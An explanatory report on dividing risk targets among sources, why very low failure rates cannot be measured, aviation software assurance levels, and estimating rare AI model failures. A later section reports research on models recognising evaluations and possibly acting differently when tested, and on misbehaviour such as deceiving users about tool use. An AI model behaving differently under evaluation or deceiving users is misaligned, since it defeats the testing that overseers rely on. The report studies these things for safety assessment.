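# Assigning required safeguards instead of numerical risk shares when failure rates cannot be measured

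## What is a risk share, and what must be known to set one?

Many kinds of harm can come from several places at once. An airliner has a number of systems whose failure could bring it down, and a country may have dozens of chemical plants or laboratories that could each have a serious accident. A regulator who wants to limit the harm as a whole has to turn that limit into a demand on each contributor. Any single plant, product, component, laboratory or artificial intelligence (AI) model that contributes to the total is a *source*. A *risk target* is a numerical limit on the total probability or frequency of the harm. *Apportionment* means dividing the target into *risk shares*, one for each source, which add up to no more than the target. With a target R and shares r₁ to rₙ for n sources, the condition is

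r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R

and a source complies if its own failure rate is no higher than its share. The shares need not be equal. A regulator can give a larger one to a source that is expensive to improve, provided that others get less.

The method works only if someone can estimate each source's failure rate. Where nobody can, regulators in fields as different as aviation software and microbiology prescribe equipment, working practices or a level of rigour in development. AI developers and some legislators now do something similar when they tie required safeguards to a model's capabilities. It is easier to judge whether such requirements can replace a numerical share after looking at a case where the numbers exist, such as civil aviation.

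### The aviation figure of one in a billion

An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how British regulators calculated an accident limit for Concorde in the 1960s. The document is an advisory circular that describes acceptable, but not compulsory, ways to show that a large aircraft's systems meet the agency's safety rule. The regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶ per hour) and roughly estimated that 10 per cent of those accidents resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. A new design ought to do no worse, so severe accidents from that cause should stay below one per ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

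This total was awkward to apply because, as the Joint Aviation Authorities, a former body of European regulators, explained in *AMJ25.1309*, nobody can say whether a design meets it until somebody has analysed all the aircraft's systems together numerically. The British regulators found that task onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. *AMJ25.1309* describes the figure of 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily".

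The FAA defines a rate such as one in a billion hours over a whole fleet, as the number of times the condition will occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average. That fits the verbal standard, "extremely improbable", which means that nobody anticipates the condition in the life of the entire fleet. But if the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer nine catastrophic accidents on average, even though each condition's share looks negligible.

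The same approach covers less serious failures, with the allowable probability falling as severity rises:

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Allowable probability in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less, but above 10⁻⁵ |
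| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less, but above 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less, but above 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

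The boundaries are orders of magnitude. For the two strictest standards, the FAA is willing to accept a calculated value up to three times the stated figure, and a value below the range always complies. The British scheme had the "hazardous" row from the start, but the American rule gained it only with the FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a final rule published in August 2024.

These figures have a smaller role than their precision suggests. The FAA adopted them in 1982 to supplement engineering and operational judgment, not to replace it, and still intends them that way. The binding limit on catastrophic conditions is written in words. In Europe, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs after it require that such a condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The ban on single failures comes from an older principle, fail-safe design, under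 which the engineer assumes that any one component will fail on any flight, however unlikely, and arranges the system so that the aircraft survives. A calculated result of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if the design breaks this principle or if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

The FAA also says that the values are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them unchanged since Concorde because it judges, from service experience, that the resulting safety is acceptable. That record is evidence for the combination of fail-safe design, judgment and calculation, but it can't be used to determine how much the division by 100 contributed. The aircraft industry might well have a similar record if it had divided by 50 or by 200.

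### What the division needs

Apportioning risk requires a total, a list of sources, a rate for each source and a rule for adding the rates. In aviation, these four inputs were obtained in very different ways.

The target for total risk came from accident history and a rough estimate of the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems. The number of conditions on the list is largely a convention. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each at 10⁻⁹, every one would comply, but the total would be three times the target. If most conditions were far below their limits, a much longer list could still meet the target. Equal division is convenient because the regulator doesn't have to find out which case is true, but it therefore doesn't ensure that the total meets the target.

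Engineers estimate the rates by combining data on how often individual parts fail. They commonly use a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the catastrophe to the part failures that could jointly cause it. The rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, so such a condition normally requires several failures together. Engineers can therefore use data on each part to estimate the rate of a combination that nobody has ever seen happen.

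The probability that at least one of several accidents happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the accidents are related, so adding them cannot understate the total risk. But multiplying failure probabilities to calculate the rate of each accident can understate it if the failures are related. Suppose that an aircraft is lost only if two control channels fail on the same one-hour flight, and that each fails with probability 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the share. If instead one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a fire or a mistake in a shared specification, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, ten times the share, even though each channel's failure rate is unchanged. The FAA warns that the independence assumed in such calculations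 may not exist in practice, and it expects separate studies of shared locations, outside events such as fire or bird strike, and common errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

If the total is weak or the list of sources is incomplete, the shares mean less, but a regulator can still write them down and check them. Without a failure rate for each source, the regulator has nothing to compare with the share. The rest of this report covers what regulators do in that case.

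### Random and systematic failures

Whether a failure has a usable rate depends largely on its cause. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, uses the standard distinction between random and systematic failures from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronic systems. A *random failure* occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, such as when a bearing wears or an insulator slowly breaks down. Nobody knows when a particular bearing will fail, but a large number of similar bearings fail at a fairly steady rate. According to the entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, this predictable rate makes probabilistic calculation possible.

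A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or procedures, and only a change to one of these removes it. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. Under the definition in *systematic failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, an investigator can reproduce the failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. If a program mishandles 29 February, every copy will fail on the same day, including one installed as a backup. Data on how quickly the circuit boards wear out don't help predict these failures.

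The names are a little misleading, because systematic failures also occur at irregular times. Schäbe points out that the defect may be constant while the event that exposes it, such as an extreme temperature, occurs at random. He also describes a mixed case in which a mechanical part designed too weak later breaks from fatigue, so the cause is a design mistake but the mechanism is ordinary wear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a contribution to a mailing list of safety engineers, objected to the definition because stray radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, which is physically random but hardly counts as degradation.

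IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones. The standard's writers seem to have chosen not to rely on numbers for systematic failures. The usual explanation, which Schäbe gives in nearly these words, is that nobody knows how to put a probability on a design mistake. That is probably too strong as a general claim, since he also allows that a probabilistic model may be valid for some systematic failures. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020), from the same mailing list, describes the omission as deliberate and controversial among specialists.

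Instead of numbers, safety standards list measures against mistakes: quality management, principles of safe design, analysis, checking and testing. According to Schäbe, the aim is to make systematic failures so rare that engineers can neglect them compared with random failures, whose rates they know. Expert groups compiled the lists from experience, and the lists differ. For example, IEC 61508 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 require burn-in (running new parts for a time so that defective ones fail before entering service) at their stricter levels. Schäbe found no mention of it in the railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 or in DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware. The lists would probably agree more if they were based on calculations of how much each measure reduces risk.

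In aviation, the FAA similarly distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or design, which may cause failures. It uses probability figures to evaluate what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. For errors in complex systems, it accepts development assurance, a planned programme of checks that are more rigorous when the possible effect is more severe. It also gives no probability for mistakes by pilots and mechanics, because it does not consider it feasible to assess one. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. Aviation's well-known 10⁻⁹ figure therefore covers only some of the ways in which a catastrophic condition can arise.

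### Rules for outcomes, designs and plans

A regulator that doesn't know the failure rate can still make other kinds of rules. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether the regulator intervenes at the planning, action or output stage of a firm's work.

An *outcome limit* restricts a result and leaves the means open. For example, a regulator may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let each employer choose between better ventilation and a different process. A risk share is an outcome limit that must also fit, together with all the other shares, under a total. Most outcome limits are not set under a total. A cap on exposure protects the workers in each plant, but it doesn't limit the total harm because it doesn't limit the number of plants.

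A *design-based requirement* applies to the action stage and states features, equipment or practices that a source must have. For example, the aviation rules exempt escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability table, because evacuations come about in so many ways that the FAA cannot determine the probability of the situations in which this equipment would have to work. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations, which it regards as acceptable for safety. The European rule has the same exemption. Regulators can set these requirements without knowing how often passengers will need a slide, but without that frequency they cannot say how much of the 10⁻⁷ a faulty slide uses up.

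*Management-based regulation*, the type Coglianese and Lazer discuss most, applies to planning. The regulator requires the firm to study its own hazards and write its own rules. The US Department of Agriculture has required this of meat and poultry processors since 1996. Before then, inspectors relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to detect microbes. Each firm must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and decide in advance what to do when the limit is exceeded. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but it can inspect the plan and the records and find the firm in violation if either is inadequate.

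Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three depends mainly on whether the government can measure the output and whether firms are alike and their technology is stable. Outcome limits are practical when the government can measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, at reasonable cost. Design-based requirements are practical when firms are similar and their technology is stable, so one prescription suits them all. The case for management-based rules is strongest where the output is hard to measure and the firms are varied or changing, because firms know more about their own operations than the regulator does. The argument is theoretical, and they caution that the benefit is only potential until the regulator finds a way to make firms plan for the public's goals as well as their own and carry out those plans.

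## When can a failure rate not be measured?

Engineers who have no failure data on a system's parts can still run the whole system and count its failures. For systematic failures, this count is often the only direct evidence of the rate, because no handbook lists failure rates for mistakes in a specification. The required running time can be calculated from the failure rate the tester wants to demonstrate, and lower rates take longer.

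### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and that its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If a tester runs it for t hours and sees no failure, high values of λ become hard to believe, because they would have made a clean run unlikely. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the tester rejects every value that gave a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value left satisfies

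e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The same numbers apply to a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, if the tester counts demands instead of hours.

| Highest failure rate the tester wants to allow | Failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free hours at 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 (125 days) | 4,600 (190 days) |
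| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion (530,000 years) |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that something happens less than once in a given period, a tester has to watch for three such periods and see nothing. Running many copies at once helps, but not enough for the strictest aviation limit. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in its operating life. Even if a particular catastrophic failure never occurred in that time, the upper limit on its rate would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 33 times the risk share of 10⁻⁹. Engineers can claim 10⁻⁹ for hardware only because they calculate it from the much higher failure rates of its parts.

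A single failure in t hours of testing raises the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate from 3/t to about 4.7/t. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the tester notices every failure. Martyn Thomas (2020), who made both points in the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, adds that the test has to start again after any change to the software, unless somebody can show that the change cannot affect reliability.

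### Why debugging records do not shorten the test

It may seem odd to give a program a failure rate at all, since the same input always produces the same answer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from outside. The aircraft or plant feeds the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs, some of which trigger a mistake. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

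1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the constant-rate model above, with λ = Kp. A flight control program typically handles about ten inputs a second. If its probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, p can be no higher than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Developers usually run a program until it fails, correct the mistake and run it again, which produces a record of how the failure rate falls. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this record and extends it to predict the failure rate after the latest correction. If the prediction were accurate enough, most of the 340,000 years of testing would be unnecessary.

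Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed six bugs. The logarithm of the probability fell roughly in a straight line, and Butler and Finelli generously assumed that this trend would continue indefinitely. If so, the program would meet the flight control requirement once developers had removed 23 bugs. But they would have to find each bug before removing it, and by then the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

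Debugging has diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the ones left are both harder to find and less worth removing. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the mean time had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken 70 times that long. In data on nine IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

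Another weakness of growth models is that the last correction may have introduced a new mistake, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that mistake could be. Littlewood considers this weakness more serious for safety systems, even when the target is modest. He therefore recommends treating the corrected program as new and counting only the failure-free operating time since the last change, so the 3/t limit applies again.

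Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly on each one, because a test can then cover centuries of use in much less time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to about 1.3 years, and with one input a month it falls to 16 days. They consider these figures optimistic, because such systems usually do more computation on each input and someone must also check each answer.

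### What a clean record predicts

An operator may care less about an upper limit on λ than about whether the program will get through the next year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and revises it in the light of the test. For an observer who considers all rates equally plausible at the start, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

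t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing, and a program must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. On the same starting assumption, the Bayesian 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is also 3/t₀, so switching to Bayesian statistics does not lower the limit.

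Littlewood and Strigini accept that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, since engineers know who wrote the program, how the team checked it and how similar programs have performed. They therefore calculate what someone would have to believe beforehand for a feasible test to be enough. In their example, the observer wants an even chance that the program will survive a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. One prior belief that gives an even chance after the test already implies a 46 per cent chance before it. The test added about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

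A strong prior belief needs evidence of its own, and a development method's track record provides only limited evidence. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer began with no view about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed that each old product met the target. Confirming a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require the same impossible test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good track record and a long failure-free test together support a somewhat stronger claim than either alone, but do not come close to meeting the strictest targets.

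Prior evidence can support a stronger claim when part of the system is very simple. Littlewood describes a complex safety system with a much simpler backup. Suppose that testing shows that the main system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and that engineers who have tried to prove the backup correct are 99 per cent sure it has no flaw. Even if a flawed backup failed every time the main system did, both would fail together on at most one demand in a million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²). Direct testing would need 4.6 million failure-free demands to show this at 99 per cent confidence. The argument assumes that whether the backup has a flaw is unrelated to whether the main system fails on a given demand. Littlewood finds this more plausible than the assumption that two separately written programs fail independently, which experiments have contradicted. But the 99 per cent is still a judgement about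 a proof, and a regulator who was only 90 per cent sure would calculate a failure rate ten times higher.

### Modest rates are within reach

Some software failure rates can be measured. Thomas gives the example of one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that takes about 200 days to demonstrate at 99 per cent confidence. He says the difficulties grow rapidly once the claim reaches one in 10,000 hours.

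Testing can demonstrate much lower failure probabilities for software that responds to separate demands, because a computer can generate and run the demands automatically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, states that demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99 per cent confidence requires 4.61 million successful tests. His team's test system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. Within a day, it could also test a small program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags on all of its roughly 134 million possible inputs. Once all of them have passed, there is no statistical uncertainty left about the program's response to them.

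Ashmore also shows why even a rough number is useful. In his example, a system fails if one mechanical part breaks, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with a probability of 10⁻². Analysts who can't measure the software's failure rate sometimes enter a token value such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the single mechanical part appear to account for all the risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and are the more urgent concern. An estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for this comparison.

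His claim is limited. Software that controls a process continuously has to be tested over hours of operation rather than over a number of demands, and he concedes that 4.61 million hours is barely plausible. The tests must also reflect the mix of inputs the software will meet in use, and an automatic checker must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The method does not cover mistakes in the original requirements.

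Another option is to design the wider system so that it doesn't depend on a failure rate that can't be proven. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection needed. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the original requirement for the software that shuts down the reactor was 10⁻⁴. Littlewood reports that the experts who reviewed it agreed on only 10⁻³, and a re-examination of the plant's safety case found that this was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the scale needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

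### Four obstacles to measurement

People who say a failure rate "cannot be measured" may mean any of four obstacles, and more testing removes only some of them.

Sometimes the permitted failure rate is too low to confirm in the time available. The rate exists, and each failure-free hour of testing lowers the upper limit that testers can place on it, but the limit falls too slowly. Testing more copies, running faster tests or setting a less demanding target can help.

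IEC 61508 sets no numerical limits for design mistakes. Littlewood calls the distinction between random and systematic failures very misleading, because when the triggering conditions will next arise is as uncertain as when a bearing will break. Design mistakes therefore cause failures at some rate in a given environment, and testers can measure that rate if it is high enough. An engineer can load a beam well beyond its normal stress and infer that it will hold under less, but software has no comparable stress to increase, and success on one input is little evidence of success on the next. Without data on parts or overload tests, testers can only measure the rate directly, so design mistakes become a serious obstacle when the permitted rate is also very low.

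Random tests cannot measure a program's failure rate when an adversary is searching for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a program fails on one input in a trillion. It will almost certainly pass a million random tests, and ordinary users may never see the failure, but someone who finds a failing input can trigger the failure every day. The failure rate then depends on how many people are looking for such inputs, how skilled they are and what they learn from earlier attempts, none of which is a property of the program. For this reason, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates reliability under stated conditions of use from security against deliberate attack, which needs its own threat analysis.

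The last obstacle arises when an event has never happened and engineers can neither tell how much relevant experience the clean record represents nor break the event down into steps with known rates. A lack of failures doesn't prevent measurement by itself, since the 3/t limit applies when there have been none, and aircraft engineers routinely calculate rates for combinations of failures that nobody has seen. But fifty years without an accident at one type of plant is weak evidence about a new type. Littlewood and Strigini point out that any statistical argument from past products assumes the new one belongs to the same population, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

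Depending on the obstacle, a regulator may know nothing about a failure rate or may know it only within wide bounds. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an example of wide bounds from tests of language models on mathematics problems. Some combinations of model and problem type produced no failures in an evaluation of size one million, so the failure probability could be anywhere from zero to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. (The upper bound is above 3 × 10⁻⁶ because it uses a stricter confidence level.) Over a billion uses, that range corresponds to between zero and about 5,300 expected failures.

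A regulator can work with such a range by treating its upper end as the rate. A source complies if its upper limit is below its risk share. If the limit is above the share, compliance is unproven, and the regulator can ask for more testing or for measures that make a failure less harmful. The drawback is that adding upper limits can overstate the total risk. If each of 100 failure conditions has an upper limit of 10⁻⁷, the limits add up to 10⁻⁵, even if the true total is a thousandth of that. When the rate is unknown, there is no upper limit to add. The range is usually wide for very low rates and design mistakes, while the rate tends to be unknown for adaptive adversaries and unprecedented events.

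### Rare failures of AI models

Large language models are software, so the same arithmetic applies to them, but Zhao lists several reasons why it is harder to use. Tasks may run over many exchanges, users differ in what they ask and in what they count as a failure, and the people or models that judge the answers make mistakes. If test results depend on one another, 2,000 observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. A change to the model or its settings can also make earlier results irrelevant.

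Developers can still estimate rates before release for fairly common kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside its other safety checks.

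For one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across all categories, the method did not clearly beat the naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better on most of the categories whose rates changed substantially. Its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003 per cent of responses, or 30,000 cases in a billion.

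To estimate failure rates below such thresholds, researchers need more information from each test than pass or fail. Language models can provide some because their output is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If a prompt produces that behaviour only once in 1,000 attempts, a single trial would almost certainly not reveal it.

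Their method uses these near misses to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers fit a line and extend it to the larger set. They tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time.

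Other methods make rare failures more frequent in the test and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from an altered, less safe version of a model that produces harmful answers more often. Reweighting the results makes it possible to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ for a given prompt from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would show only that the probability was below about 0.6 per cent. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of milder ones. If one prompt in ten passes a low threshold of severity, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing four thresholds is 10⁻⁴.

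These methods recover some of what Littlewood and Strigini found missing from ordinary software, a measurable quantity that changes gradually as failure approaches. But they assume that the trend or the weighting remains valid where nobody has checked it. Jones and colleagues verified their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models handle billions of prompts a day. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which are expensive rather than catastrophic. They warn that their probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

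Testing also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does in use, and there is growing evidence against this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two of Anthropic's models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. A tester who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

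A model may act differently when it recognises a test, although recognition alone does not prove that it does. Research reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) links spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In other experiments, altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. If recognition lowers the failure rate during testing, a longer test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Williams and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their test prompts are real conversations, and the models show signs of recognising a test about as often as in ordinary use. This approach is harder to use for catastrophic behaviour, because ordinary conversations rarely offer an opportunity for it.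 Testers have to construct the situations, which makes them easier to recognise.

All four obstacles apply to catastrophic harm from AI models. Suppose a service gives a billion responses a day and a regulator would tolerate one catastrophic response in ten years. Demonstrating this directly at 95 per cent confidence would take about 11 trillion clean responses, or 30 years of traffic. The failures come from training and design, so a rate cannot be calculated from a catalogue of parts. Some users would be adversaries. Jones and colleagues assume attackers who do not adapt to the model, and a simulation based on past conversations cannot include attacks invented after release. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real traffic, but no one has observed a catastrophe that could be used to check a forecast of catastrophic harm.

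For a fixed model and a fixed set of prompts, testers can often put an upper limit on how often the model produces a particular dangerous answer, even if the limit is loose. But the answer can cause a catastrophe only if somebody also wants to use it, has the skill and materials, and escapes detection. Testing the model does not measure the rates of these later steps, so a numerical risk model for AI would have to get them from elsewhere. A regulator may therefore have wide bounds on the rate of dangerous answers but not know the rate of catastrophe, which is the quantity that a risk share would limit.

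## How do assurance levels replace failure rates for safety-critical software?

After touchdown, an airliner raises panels on top of its wings, called ground spoilers, to cut lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. A computer normally commands them to rise, using readings from several sensors. A hypothetical spoiler system shows how aviation authorities treat the hardware and software of the same function differently.

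### One function, two requirements

The manufacturer first lists the ways in which the function could go wrong. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway. If they rise while the aircraft is still fifty metres up, it may hit the ground. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a function that acts incorrectly or without a command is often more dangerous than one that doesn't work at all. If the manufacturer classifies unwanted deployment in flight as catastrophic, the ban on single failures and the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour apply.

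Engineers can calculate failure probabilities for the hardware. Suppose the spoilers rise only if two computers both command it, and hardware faults cause each computer to give a false command at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the faults are independent, the probability that both occur on the same one-hour flight is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. The FAA also wants designers to eliminate, as far as practical, dangerous faults that can stay hidden. For those that remain, one accepted approach is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can stay hidden to no more than 1 in 1,000. If a wheel sensor sticks in the "on the ground" position once in a million hours, a person or an automatic test has to check it at least every 1,000 hours.

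This arithmetic does not cover a mistake in the program. If both computers run the same software, such a mistake would make them give the false command together.

The FAA treats such mistakes differently because they can be harder to find in complex systems. In simple systems, manufacturers have traditionally found them through exhaustive tests, direct inspection and similar methods that can describe the system's behaviour completely. In a complex or highly integrated system, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states of the system and its neighbouring systems, or impractical because it would require too many tests. A program that reads ten 16-bit sensor values has about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs, before counting its memory of earlier readings.

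For these systems the applicant may use development assurance, which aims to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Its rigour depends on the severity of the failure. Because the spoiler failure is classified as catastrophic, the spoilers must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ for random hardware failures, and their software requires development assurance level (DAL) A, which is assigned from the severity rather than calculated from the hardware limit.

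### What each level demands

The FAA accepts DO-178C, a document from the American standards body RTCA, as one way to assure airborne software. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series back to 1982. The second revision, DO-178B (1992), increased the number of assurance levels and tied them to the worst effect faulty software could have on the aircraft. The committee that finished DO-178C in 2011 mostly corrected and clarified this text and added supplements on newer techniques.

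DO-178C sets objectives that software must meet. For example, the software's high-level requirements must comply with those of the aircraft system, and the finished program must be compatible with the computer it will run on. Applicants can choose how to meet each objective, subject to the authority's approval. But none of the objectives is a failure rate, so DO-178C is closer to a design-based requirement than to an outcome limit.

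The table uses counts published by Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools. "With independence" means someone other than the item's developer must do the check.

| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | With independence | Required coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
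| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the Level D case rests mainly on sound high-level requirements and a program that satisfies them. Level C adds evidence about the steps between those requirements and the program, including the software's architecture and its detailed, low-level requirements. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for twelve more.

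The last column concerns structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have run. Suppose the program raises the spoilers if there is weight on the wheels, the wheels are spinning and the thrust levers are at idle. Under definitions from LDRA, another tool vendor, *statement coverage* requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. One test with all three conditions true is enough to run the instruction that raises the spoilers. *Decision coverage* also requires a test in which at least one condition is false, so that the program does not raise them.

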